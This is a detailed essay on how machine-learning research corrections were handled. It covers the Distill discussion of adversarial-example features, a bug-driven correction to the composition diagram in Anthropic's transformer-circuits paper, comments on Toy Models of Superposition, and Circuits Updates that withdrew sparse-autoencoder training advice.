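Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, noticed that in the paper's plot of five network designs, an older design called VGG learned much less from the shifted-label images than the others. VGG is also the usual network for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, because newer designs such as ResNet give poor results. Nakano swapped in a ResNet that had been through robust training, changed nothing else in the code, and got pictures about as good as VGG's, though noisier.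 He judged them by eye and picked the best output for each network by hand. He said he couldn't explain why VGG works so well, since AlexNet, an even older design, was more robust but had a reputation for doing style transfer badly. The authors then tested AlexNet and found that style transfer worked when they used its early layers, and that the early layers of both VGG and AlexNet are nearly as robust as those of the robust ResNet.

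Justin Gilmer of Google Brain and Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley wanted researchers to stop concentrating on tiny, deliberate changes to inputs. They argued that models rely on many kinds of superficial patterns, and that adversarial examples are one symptom. They cited an experiment in which filtered images looked plain grey to people, but models trained on them named the right ImageNet class 50% of the time. They also warned that training against attacks can do harm, since it had cut one model's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The paper's authors agreed that the field needs a wider notion of robustness. Neither this comment nor Nakano's contradicted anything in the paper.

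### What reached the paper

In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues listed two "non-claims", ideas that readers had taken from the paper but that the authors said they had never intended: that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and that they come purely from the dataset. The paper's title makes the first easy to infer, and the authors credited Nakkiran with showing them that it was a natural misunderstanding. They promised to update the paper.

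Ilyas and colleagues kept the promise quickly, last revising the preprint on 12 August 2019, six days after the discussion appeared. It now cites Nakkiran in a footnote to the introduction for adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features, and again in the passage on transfer. After the definitions, they added a remark acknowledging the gap that Goh found, and they report his leakage test in another footnote. In the acknowledgements, they thank all six commenters for replicating and extending the results, and Nakkiran for suggesting a further experiment, which is in an appendix. The reference list links to the discussion as a whole and to the comments by Goh and Nakkiran. It has no entry for Wallace's comment, although his was the most direct challenge to how Ilyas and colleagues interpreted their main experiment.

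The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, has the same remark and footnotes. The conference's web page for the paper shows the title and abstract but doesn't mention the discussion.

None of this changed the paper's main claim. The revised abstract still attributes adversarial examples "directly" to non-robust features, and the introduction still presents vulnerability as "a direct result" of sensitivity to useful features in the data. An appendix still calls vulnerability "mainly a property of the dataset", which is hard to reconcile with the second non-claim. The authors put their concession in a footnote, which a hurried reader will miss. The discussion produced qualifications, a better account of what the definition fails to capture, and independent evidence that the central experiment works, but no erratum.

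The three peer reviews on the NeurIPS page for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) are favourable and contain good questions. One reviewer thought the definition of a feature might seem too simplistic and wondered whether some training methods are especially prone to produce non-robust features. Another asked how much the relabelling result depended on the size of the permitted change. The Distill commenters raised similar points, but no reviewer mentions having run an experiment. It would be unfair to expect the same work from both, because reviewers have to decide whether to accept a paper and the commenters did not.

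### Later tests of the thesis

Researchers kept testing the paper's thesis after the discussion. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that non-robust features respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. If so, the disputed paper divides visible from invisible features too sharply, as Goh's two comments also suggested.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) made a more serious challenge. It tested the non-robust features that ordinary classifiers learn from labelled images in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels, and found them of little use. It concluded that such features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This doesn't contradict the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, or the replications, but it does count against the idea that the features belong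 to the data itself, since a real property of cats ought to help however the network is trained. The 2019 replies had partly allowed for this, because the second non-claim accepts that only certain network designs may be able to learn these features. No commenter ran this test in 2019.

*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* gave another answer to Nakano's question about VGG. It traced ResNet's poor pictures to residual connections, which let a signal skip layers and which VGG doesn't have. Robust training may therefore have fixed ResNet's pictures even if robustness is not why VGG makes good ones, a possibility Nakano had raised.

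### Objections to the format

Distill's editors chose the commenters, so they could have picked gentle ones. Their choice looks reasonable, since it included two sceptics, and Nakkiran and Wallace directly challenged the paper's main argument. But at least one editor, Olah, was also involved in the commenters' work. Nakkiran thanks him for motivating his comment, and Goh thanks him for technical discussion. Ilyas and his colleagues, who wrote the disputed paper, also helped their critics by giving Nakkiran details of their set-up and pointing Nakano to relevant literature. This cooperation probably improved the experiments. It also means that the good-natured tone of the replies, several of which open by praising the comment, is weak evidence that no harsher criticism was available. A researcher without an invitation could still open an issue on GitHub, but it wouldn't come with a DOI or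 a reply.

Two editors had to recruit commenters, edit six comments and a long set of replies, and hold all of it back until everyone had finished. Distill's editors were already short of time and could not have done this for many papers. Some mistakes still got through. The collected replies contain the placeholder "LINK" twice where a reference should be, although the copies of those replies beneath the individual comments don't have it. Goh's comment on linear features ends with unfilled template text about the contributions of someone called Alex.

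Joint publication kept Nakkiran's counterexample from readers until the replies were ready, although it would have been useful to them as soon as he had it. But it also let readers see both sides of the argument together, with the misunderstandings already cleared up.

Distill did not publish the paper under discussion. The editors could therefore pick any paper in the field, including one more important than most of their submissions, but they could not add a note to the original. The paper links to its critics only because Ilyas and colleagues chose to add the links. Authors who resented the criticism could have left their paper unchanged.

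The editors hoped to run more discussions of this kind. It is unclear whether they ever published a second one before the hiatus.

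## Correction notes and comment sections inside Transformer Circuits papers

Distill's editors could not add a note to the paper they discussed in 2019, but Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its own papers, so it can put a correction next to a mistake. It did this only in part for a diagram in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where a software bug had made a small model look simpler than it was.

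### How the paper measures composition

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers that have attention heads but not the layers of neurons found in normal models. In one section they analyze a model with two layers of heads. A head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first layer through the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token.

At the token where it is working, a head forms a query, roughly a description of what it is looking for. At each token it might copy from, it forms a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, the information it copies if the two match. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value, and W_O writes the result back to the residual stream. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these Q-, K- and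 V-composition. The induction head in the letter about Mrs Okafor finds the earlier head's mark through its own keys, so this is K-composition.

The authors score K-composition between two heads as

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K belongs to the later head and W_OV = W_O W_V to the earlier one. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm: square every entry of the matrix, add up the squares and take the square root. The top of the fraction is large if the earlier head writes in directions that the later head's keys pick up. The bottom stops heads with large weights from scoring highly for that reason alone. The authors then subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. For Q-composition they use the transpose of W_QK, and for V-composition the later head's own W_OV.

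The composition scores are informative because heads can easily read from and write to different parts of the residual stream, which typically has 768 dimensions in these models, while each head works with 64. In the original diagram, several second-layer heads had strong K-composition with a single first-layer head, the one that mostly attends to the previous token, and no other pairs stood out. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" concluded that most heads work alone, and it explained the one exception by describing induction heads.

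### A shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for norms

The matrices in these scores are large but contain little information, since everything passes through a head's 64 dimensions. Each is a product AB, where A is 768 × 64 and B is 64 × 768. The reversed product, BA, is only 64 × 64, so it has 4,096 entries instead of 589,824. Some quantities are the same for AB and BA, including the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the non-zero eigenvalues. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues recommend using BA to compute eigenvalues, which is valid and can replace a 50,000 × 50,000 calculation with a 64 × 64 one.

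The team had written a library for handling these products, and the library used the same swap to compute Frobenius norms. Two small matrices show why this fails:

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]  B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

AB = [[0, 0], [0, 0]]  BA = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

AB and BA both have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, so a programmer who checked only those quantities would not notice the swap. But the norm of AB is 0 and the norm of BA is 1. Suppose B belongs to the earlier head and A to the later one. B writes only in the first direction and A reads only from the second, so the later head receives nothing. The correct score is therefore 0, but the swap gives the maximum score.

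Chris Olah, who signed the correction, guesses that the programmer reasoned about eigenvalues, but the norm depends on singular values. The singular values of a matrix M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, and they can change when A and B are swapped. The norm could have been computed quickly and correctly from the trace of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), where both factors are 64 × 64. This trace equals ‖AB‖², which is the trace of BᵀAᵀAB, because moving the first matrix in a product to the end doesn't change the trace.

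### What the code computed instead

Written out in full, the top of the K-composition score is

‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖

with W_Q and W_K from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one. The library instead took the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O. Olah gives both and does not settle which one produced the diagram, so a reader who wanted to reproduce the faulty plot would have to try each.

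In either version, the later head's W_Q ends up next to the earlier head's W_V. The score therefore also depends on whether the later head builds its query from the same kind of information that the earlier head moves. An induction head and a previous-token head meet this condition. In the letter, the earlier head copies the identity of "Mrs" onto the next token, and the induction head, at the second "Mrs", searches for that same identity. This pair therefore scored very highly, while pairs that composed for some other purpose did not show up. Olah points out that the accidental quantity is interesting in its own right, and it would probably make a good detector of induction heads. The bug was also hard to notice, because the faulty diagram agreed with the theory that the paper went on to present.

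In the corrected plot, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main change is that two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. This presumably lets an induction head match a longer stretch of text, such as "dear Mrs" instead of just "Mrs". Olah describes the overall effect as more composition than the team had thought.

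"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" supports its theory of induction heads with two tests besides the diagram. In the first, the model was given a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places even though ordinary statistics about language could not help them. In the second, the relevant matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, as matrices that match or copy tokens should. Swapping the order of matrix multiplication is valid in this test because it doesn't change the nonzero eigenvalues.

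"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tested V-composition separately. A first run of the model recorded every head's attention pattern. A second run kept those patterns fixed and removed the heads' outputs from the residual stream, but saved them. Each later run put the saved outputs back, which allowed paths through one more head. The changes in the model's prediction error showed that these longer paths mattered very little. The paper stressed that this test could not measure Q- or K-composition and noted that a variant could, but it did not report running that variant. The claim damaged by the bug, that only one earlier head mattered for K-composition, therefore had no second test to support it.

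### The notice and its missing date

The authors left the faulty diagram in place and added a box headed "Correction" directly above it. The box attributes the error to a bug in a library and refers readers to a detailed comment and a corrected figure further down. Readers who come only for the diagram will therefore see a warning, but the box doesn't explain what is wrong with the diagram. The explanation is near the end of the page, after the rest of the analysis and the review of related work.

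The text below the diagram still reads "there is only significant K-composition, and only with one layer 0 head", but the corrected plot shows that a second head in layer 0, the first layer, also matters. A later passage still attributes heads that look further back than the previous token to "other 2-layer models", although this model turned out to have one. The introduction, which singles out induction heads as particularly notable, doesn't mention the correction, and neither does Anthropic's company page for the paper.

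Leaving old text alone lets readers see what the authors believed at the time, but the case for doing so is much stronger when each affected statement is marked. The box here covers only the diagram, so a reader may reasonably assume that the surrounding sentences are still correct. A note of a dozen words after the wrong sentence would have been enough.

The correction has no date, and Olah doesn't say who found the bug. In a 2023 online forum discussion about a different objection, he said that he had written the library himself, that the bug had led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in the two-layer model, and that this was on a list of corrections he planned to make to past papers. The correction must therefore have appeared after that comment, more than a year after the paper.

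The latest possible date is harder to determine. Olah's February 2023 summary of follow-up research appears above the correction in the comment section and doesn't mention the bug, which would fit a later date for the correction. The team's January 2024 list of recently added comments includes none for this paper, so the correction probably wasn't added in the last weeks of 2023. Both clues are weak. The correction box has no date, but archived copies of the page from before and after the change would settle the question.

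### Who writes the comments

The 2021 paper's comment section is in principle open to other researchers, but none from outside the team have contributed, and Olah wrote both the summary and the correction in it. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022, has many more comments. It demonstrated superposition by training very small networks on artificial data with known features. The team invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results.

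The page has ten comments, and six of them report replications. Kshitij Sachan, an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced every plot in two of the main sections and one plot from a third. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots like those in three sections and found it surprisingly easy. Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of the University of Tübingen, and a group led by Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, also reproduced several of the results. None reported a failure. The researchers who replicated results before publication also worked without the original code, writing their own from the description in an early draft.

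The authors told Wu and Mossing that the replication made them more confident that their surprising results did not come from a quirk or bug in their own implementation. A bug of that kind affected the composition diagram in the 2021 paper. The paper's formula was right but the code was wrong, so anyone who computed the scores from the formula, with an ordinary norm, would have got different results. That check would have taken more work than the replication, because a toy model of superposition takes little more than a page of code, whereas composition scores require a trained language model. The team offers readers of the 2021 paper a library for interactive visualisations but doesn't mention releasing the model.

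Some comments go beyond replication. Of the ten, the one by Tom McGrath of DeepMind comes closest to a correction. He solved the smallest case exactly, with two features squeezed into one dimension. The paper's diagram of when superposition occurs was based on a few candidate settings of the weights. McGrath found one that the paper had missed, in which both features have nearly the same weight, about 1/√2, so the network can't tell them apart. This is the best solution when both features are important and often present. The authors replied that they had not realised this could happen unless the features were correlated. McGrath's solution also explains why the diagram was blurry where its regions meet, since the best weights shift gradually there.

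Another comment, by Tom Henighan and Olah, who both co-wrote the paper, qualifies one of its results. Features in the toy networks had often arranged themselves into regular shapes, such as pentagons. Henighan and Olah found that this depends on how many features are competing for room, and that the shapes tend to be cleaner with more competition and with longer training. They later called the shapes perhaps the most surprising result in the paper, but they published the qualification as a comment rather than beside that result.

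Neel Nanda's comment concerns an assumption behind the whole paper, that features correspond to directions. Other researchers had trained a language model on random legal games of Othello. They could recover the board state from the model's activations with a small neural network, but not with a simpler linear method, which should have worked if the model stored the board as directions. Olah predicted that the model might use directions for a different set of features, and Nanda then found them. The model plays both colours, so it tracks whether a piece is "mine" or "the opponent's", not whether it is black or white. Nanda considers this good evidence for the assumption because the assumption could have failed, and because the prediction went against the results available at the time.

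Some of the comments came well after the paper. Hobbhahn mentions replicating most of the findings of a follow-up study, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), so he must have written after its publication on 5 January 2023. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture contributed an early test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On artificial data, an SAE recovered features almost identical to the true ones, but the results on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the SAEs were too small or undertrained. The article's discussion of earlier research now also mentions this work and describes it as a follow-up to the original publication, so readers can tell that the sentence was added later.

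Comments added long after a paper is published are easy to miss, since people who have finished a paper rarely go back to the end of it. In January 2024 the team added a "New Comment Digest" to its *Circuits Updates* because such comments "might not be seen". The digest listed new comments on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team's October 2023 paper, which used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer language model. Nanda replicated the paper's main results. The digest is a simple, sensible way to reach people who follow the team's updates, many of whom will have read the paper when it came out, while the comment section serves people who read the paper later. Those who read the paper before a comment was added and don't follow the updates will still miss it.

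The team chooses what appears in these sections and publishes no rules for the choice. Anyone with a free account could post a complaint publicly on Distill, but a Thread reader who disagrees can write to the paper's correspondence address, with no guarantee of a result. All ten comments on *Toy Models of Superposition* are friendly, and most of the outside commenters say they admired the paper or built on it. Distill's editors recruited two sceptics for their discussion of adversarial examples, whereas the 2021 paper's sceptics published their criticism elsewhere.

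### The objection about skip-trigrams

The 2023 forum discussion in which Olah mentioned the bug began with one of these criticisms. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely", and wrote that a reader could get these rules directly from the model's weights. A critic showed that this is false as a mathematical claim.

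The critic's example is a language with only four sentences: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter after Q. No single earlier letter helps, because A, B, C and D each appear in one sentence ending in T and one ending in F. Adding up the effects of single letters doesn't help either. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which each letter pushes the prediction towards T. The sentences ending in T require a + c and b + d to be positive, and the sentences ending in F require a + d and b + c to be negative. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, which can't be both positive and negative.

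A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. When B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. When the sentence begins with A instead, that head attends to the next letter and writes T for C and F for D. The second head attends to A when A is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it writes F for C and T for D. This works because each head has a fixed amount of attention, so a token that attracts most of it can switch off the rules for all the others, an effect that a table of separate rules leaves out.

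Elhage and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, but they did not develop the point. In the discussion, Olah said he thought of the effect as competition between skip-trigrams, much as one protein can block another from binding. He explained that "independent" in the paper referred to the heads, not the rules. He admitted he had not realised competition could produce this behaviour, and promised to link from the paper to the critic's example. He eventually posted the correction to the composition diagram, which was on the same list of planned changes, but the comment section still has no entry on skip-trigrams.

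It is less clear how much the objection matters for models trained on real text. Some researchers tried to measure this, and the critic summarized the results by saying that skip-trigrams and simple word-pair statistics describe such a model fairly well but not excellently. If so, the paper's account is a useful approximation, but the paper states it too strongly.

### What induction heads do

Critics also disputed the paper's best-known result, that induction heads run a simple match-and-copy algorithm. Researchers at Redwood tested this account with causal scrubbing, which takes the parts of a model's computation that an explanation treats as irrelevant and replaces them with values from other inputs. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform about as well as before. One critic concluded from such work that the algorithm "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing",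 and thought many readers took the induction-head hypothesis to be much stronger than the evidence supported.

Olah describes the same research very differently in the comment section of the 2021 paper. He writes that several researchers reproduced the general results about induction heads, and that Chan and colleagues used causal scrubbing "to more rigorously characterize" them. Both statements are true, but a newcomer would conclude from them that later work had confirmed the original account and added some detail. The newcomer would not learn from them that people close to that work thought the account left out most of what the heads do.

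The authors have a good case. Olah argued in the forum discussion that an imprecise description of one job is different from a head that does several unrelated jobs. If a researcher decides that a neuron detects golden retrievers, and it turns out to detect floppy ears on several breeds of dog, the description was wrong but the neuron still does one job. He thought the causal scrubbing results refined the description of induction heads in this way. The paper had also presented the simple algorithm as the minimal version and had allowed for heads that match longer passages. Olah didn't find it surprising that the heads do some general copying, because the paper had introduced them as a kind of copying head.

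The critic in that exchange partly agreed, conceding that the causal scrubbing results were probably not about whether the heads have one purpose. Olah acknowledged that his own evidence on that question was thin, because he had only looked informally at the heads' behaviour on many random examples of text. Elsewhere, a researcher who recommends the paper to beginners agreed that it somewhat overclaims about tiny models, but kept recommending it because it teaches people how to think about the parts of a transformer.

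The critics were right that the simple algorithm doesn't fully describe the heads in the two-layer model. The corrected diagram supports them, because it shows two of those heads reading from a second earlier head that the algorithm doesn't need. But the diagram cannot show how much of the heads' effect the algorithm accounts for, so the stronger phrase "isn't much" needs the causal scrubbing results to support it. The repeated-sequence test and the replications support the paper's claim that induction heads are a real and recurring kind of head.

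Olah could have included this in the summary without losing anything important. He cautions readers there that Wang and colleagues analysed the circuit they described only on a narrow range of text, but his sentence on induction heads, the paper's own discovery, has no similar caution.

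## Circuits Updates that withdrew earlier training advice

The Thread's comment sections are attached to finished papers, but Anthropic's interpretability team published much of its practical advice to other researchers, such as how to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), in the Circuits Updates instead. The team also withdrew some of that advice there, sometimes adding a notice to the old post and sometimes not.

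### How often the updates appear

The July 2023 update already asked readers to treat its notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey's October 2026 update repeats the request word for word. The same preamble warns that some notes cover minor points that the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about", so errors in those notes are unlikely to be fixed in a later, more careful version.

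In August and September 2025 the team called the Circuits Updates "monthly updates", but they came out less often than that. By the dates in RSS Parrot's relay of the site's feed, 19 of the 38 calendar months from May 2023 to June 2026 have an update. The team published two in 2023, eight in 2024 and seven in 2025. It published none for 189 days between July 2023 and January 2024, and none for 187 days between 26 November 2025 and 1 June 2026.

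The updates have also become smaller. The January 2024 update had eleven items, including a list of open problems and a digest of new comments on papers. The four most recent known updates, from November 2025 to October 2026, each have a single note.

Most of the team's withdrawals of training advice date from early 2024, when it published an update in each of four consecutive months. The monthly schedule probably helped, since a researcher who found a problem could report it within weeks instead of editing the old post or waiting much longer for the next update.

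### Ghost grads as first published

On 23 January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton recommended in *Circuits Updates* a method called ghost grads for reviving dead features. To calculate how strongly a feature is active, an SAE computes a pre-activation pᵢ from the model's activations, then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A dead feature has a negative pᵢ on every token, so it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights leave the output at zero, so training does not change them. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team's October 2023 paper, had dealt with this by resampling, which means periodically giving dead features new weights.

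Ghost grads instead adds a term to the training loss. In simplified form, for one activation x:

r = x − Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

g = Σ over dead features of exp(pᵢ) dᵢ

added loss = c · ‖r − s·g‖²

Here r is the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A feature counts as dead if it hasn't been active for 2 million tokens. The SAE runs a second time with only the dead features, and with an exponential in place of ReLU, to produce g. At p = −3, ReLU's value and slope are both zero, whereas the exponential's are both 0.05, so training can change the feature. The factor s scales g to half the length of r, and c scales the added loss to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats both factors as constants when it computes the slopes.

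The added loss therefore always equals the reconstruction loss, so only its slope affects training. Suppose r has length 1 and the dead features, after scaling, give a vector of length 0.5 in the same direction. A longer vector would be closer to r, so training raises the features' pre-activations, and some eventually become positive, reactivating those features. Jermyn and Templeton wrote that the model "tends to" receive this upward signal. By the formula, the added loss pushes the combined output up only if that output points within 60 degrees of r. Otherwise it pushes the output down while turning the features' directions towards r.

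Jermyn and Templeton claimed that SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the computation, but they argued that this was often worthwhile, because more than half the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. If half the features die, a researcher has to train a million to end up with 500,000 live ones. Training 500,000 with ghost grads takes about as much computation, so the method saves computation only when more than half would otherwise die.

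That argument is about large SAEs, which researchers mostly need for large models. Jermyn and Templeton didn't say which models they had tested ghost grads on. The same update described SAEs for an eight-layer model and for models with billions of parameters, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the method worked on those too.

### The bug, and then the withdrawal

A month later, on 23 February, Conerly (2024) reported in *Circuits Updates* that a bug had caused the code to mark every feature as dead for the first K steps of training. None should have been marked, because training had only just begun and no feature could yet have been inactive for 2 million tokens. The bug therefore gave the extra push to all features at the start, including those working normally.

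Conerly then removed the bug, and the training loss got worse. This loss excluded the ghost grads term, so the comparison was fair. The bug had presumably affected the January results. If so, the steps that Jermyn and Templeton described differed slightly from those the team had run, and anyone who followed them exactly would have got a slightly worse SAE than the team's. Conerly didn't give the value of K, so nobody could reproduce the bug exactly.

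He also admitted that ghost grads had been "a big improvement" on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. He added that the team didn't understand well why or when the method helped, and expected that there were better ways to handle dead features.

This is a very good correction because Conerly reported a bug that had worked in the team's favour, limited the claim to the models he had evidence for, and admitted that he couldn't explain the effect. Few journal papers would have room for any of this. However, he didn't give the size of either effect in the text, so readers couldn't tell whether "little difference" meant half a per cent or five.

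In *Circuits Updates* on 21 March, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) withdrew the recommendation. They wrote that they "no longer see meaningful improvements" from several earlier changes, including ghost grads. They attributed this to "a number of other changes, including bug fixes", that the team had made since, and promised to describe those changes after checking them further.

On 26 April, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues (2024) described a new training recipe in *Circuits Updates*. They had stopped using ghost grads and resampling because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. This figure isn't directly comparable with January's "often zero" because the definition of a dead feature had changed. In April a feature counted as dead only after 10 million samples without activity, five times as many as before, so the new rule counts fewer features as dead.

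They considered the most important change to be a new sparsity penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. The older penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ, has a loophole. An SAE can cut a feature's strength from 2 to 0.2 and lengthen its direction from 1 to 10. The reconstruction stays the same, and the penalty falls by nine tenths. The team had closed the loophole by forcing every direction to have length 1. The new penalty multiplies strength by length, which gives 2 in both cases, so the SAE can choose the lengths freely.

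Conerly, Templeton and colleagues didn't identify which of the changes had kept features alive, and acknowledged that they hadn't tested every decision separately. One possible cause is the gradual increase in λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. In February, Templeton, Batson and Henighan had attributed dead features to the sparsity penalty killing them before they found a useful direction, and starting the penalty at zero gives features more time to find one.

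The April update also says the team had been working only to lower the training loss, although this wasn't their ultimate goal. They generally welcomed a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the recipe at about the same loss. Dropping ghost grads was an easy decision by that standard, because it simplified the recipe and saved about half the computation.

The original idea could still be right. Anthropic's June 2024 update noted that OpenAI researchers were using a variant of ghost grads in a different kind of SAE. In January 2025, Anthropic's team itself returned to an extra loss for inactive features. This "pre-act loss" applies a small penalty to features that don't fire. In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found it "extremely helpful" against dead features, but they didn't mention ghost grads or compare the two.

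### Banners on the old posts

The team later added a notice to the January post, directly under the heading "Ghost Grads: An improvement on resampling". It reads "Our views on ghost grads have changed" and refers readers to the March update. The same notice appears above Conerly's February note on the bug. The team withdrew its advice on Beta1 and pruning with a similar notice on February's list of improvements to SAE training.

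Beta1 is a setting of Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Adam keeps a running average of the slopes it has computed,

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

where gₜ is the slope at the current step. With β₁ at 0.9, the usual value, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. With β₁ at zero, which the team had recommended in February, Adam follows the latest slope alone. The April recipe has 0.9 again, with no comment on the change. It also has no pruning step (pruning means cutting weak parts out of a network).

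These are forward links, placed where they are most useful. Readers who reach the January post from a search engine see the banner before the method, which is better than the treatment of the composition diagram in the 2021 framework paper. The original text also stays in place.

The banners are less clear about what happened. They are undated, so readers can tell only that the team added them on or after 21 March 2024, when the update they refer to came out. They also don't give the reason for the change or its direction, since "changed" could mean that the team now likes ghost grads more. Readers have to follow the link to find out, and the description there is "other changes".

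The January banner also skips the February update and links directly to March, so a reader who follows it doesn't learn about the bug or the poor results on larger models. The March update mentions "bug fixes" only in general terms. The actual reason for withdrawing the advice, that fewer than 1% of features were dying anyway, is in the April update, and the March update has no banner linking to it. The full story of ghost grads is spread across four posts, and the banners link to only one of them.

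Readers who followed the site through its feed got even less information. The March 2024 update is described there as "A collection of small updates from the Anthropic Interpretability Team", the same description given to the five updates around it. Later entries list their topics.

The team could reasonably answer that it had asked for these notes to be read as remarks at a lab meeting, where nobody issues dated corrections. If every withdrawn tip required a full explanation, the team would probably publish fewer tips, and Conerly might not have reported a bug in a method he already doubted. But colleagues at a lab meeting can ask what "other changes" means, and they will hear next month that the method has been dropped. Strangers who read the post two years later have neither advantage. A training recipe is also more likely than most remarks to end up in other people's code and stay there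 until someone notices a reason to remove it.

### The tanh penalty

February's update also reported a failure. The usual sparsity penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, in which features come out weaker than they should. Take one feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 3. With λ = 1, the SAE minimises

(3 − f)² + f

and the best value of f is 2.5. The penalty charges the same price for every unit of strength, so the SAE saves a little by understating it.

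Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues tried replacing the penalty with (A/B)·tanh(B·f), where A and B are constants. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off. With A = 1 and B = 2, the new penalty has a slope of 1 near zero, so it pushes weakly active features down as hard as the old one did. At a strength of 3 the slope is about 0.00002, so it barely shrinks strongly active features.

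At the same number of active features, SAEs trained with the tanh penalty preserved more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and many were active far too often, the worst on more than 10% of tokens. By comparison, in an SAE with 256,000 features of which 20 are active at a time, the average feature is active on one token in 12,800. The researchers adjusted both constants and tried small changes to the SAE's design, without success. They considered whether tanh penalises strong activity too little overall, but if so, a large enough penalty should have removed the overactive features, and it didn't. They put the work aside and wrote that the tanh approach "no longer seems promising".

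In January 2025, tanh was in the team's recommended recipe. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues used the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(4 fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

Each feature now had its own threshold and output zero below it, a design called JumpReLU that the team took from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. With a factor of 4 inside the tanh, a feature with a scaled strength of 0.5 already incurs 96% of the maximum penalty, so the total penalty is close to a count of the active features. The authors noted that they used tanh where Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used another penalty, but they didn't explain why or mention that the team had rejected tanh eleven months earlier.

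The closest thing to an explanation is a note in the June 2024 update about two other designs that also reduce shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep only the K strongest features for each token, and Gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The TopK SAEs had many more overactive features than a standard SAE. With K = 50, for instance, 261 features were active on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in a standard SAE. To test whether this made the TopK SAEs worse, the researchers scored by hand how consistent and complex the patterns of 100 features were, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They found no clear difference. They concluded that the overactive features in the February experiment "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in large SAEs with few features active at a time.

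That reassessment is by analogy, since the note doesn't report a new test of tanh. It also has a clear limit, because with K = 100, dozens of features were active on more than one token in ten, and most of those made no sense. Another part of the same update, which reviews other groups' work on evaluating SAEs, still cites the tanh experiment as a case where the numbers improved while interpretability got worse. It doesn't mention the reassessment.

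The team's change of mind was probably justified, given the new design and the June results, but only someone who had read all three updates would know about it. February's note on tanh still describes the method as unpromising and has no banner, although the same page has two others. The team marked advice that it had stopped following, but it didn't mark this note after it started using a method it had advised against. Both kinds of change are equally useful to know about for a researcher choosing a penalty.

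### A missing square root

The January 2025 recipe has the only formal erratum of the group. A sentence at the top corrects the starting values for the SAE's weights from U(−1/n, 1/n), given in an earlier version, to U(−1/√n, 1/√n). U(−a, a) means that each value is a random number between −a and a, and n is the number of values in the activation that the SAE reads.

The mistake gets worse as models get larger. A random number between −a and a has an average square of a²/3, so a direction with n such entries has a length of about a·√(n/3). This length is always about 0.58 with the correct formula but shrinks as n grows with the wrong one.

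| n | Limit on each entry, as first published | Limit on each entry, corrected | Length of a feature's direction, as first published | Length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.58 |
| 16,384 | 0.00006 | 0.008 | 0.0045 | 0.58 |

For n = 4,096 the published values were 64 times too small. The error carried over to the encoder, the half of the SAE that detects features, because the recipe copies the encoder's starting weights from the same directions and scales them by a constant. A reader could have suspected the error by comparing the recipe with the April 2024 one, which recommended starting lengths between 0.05 and 1.

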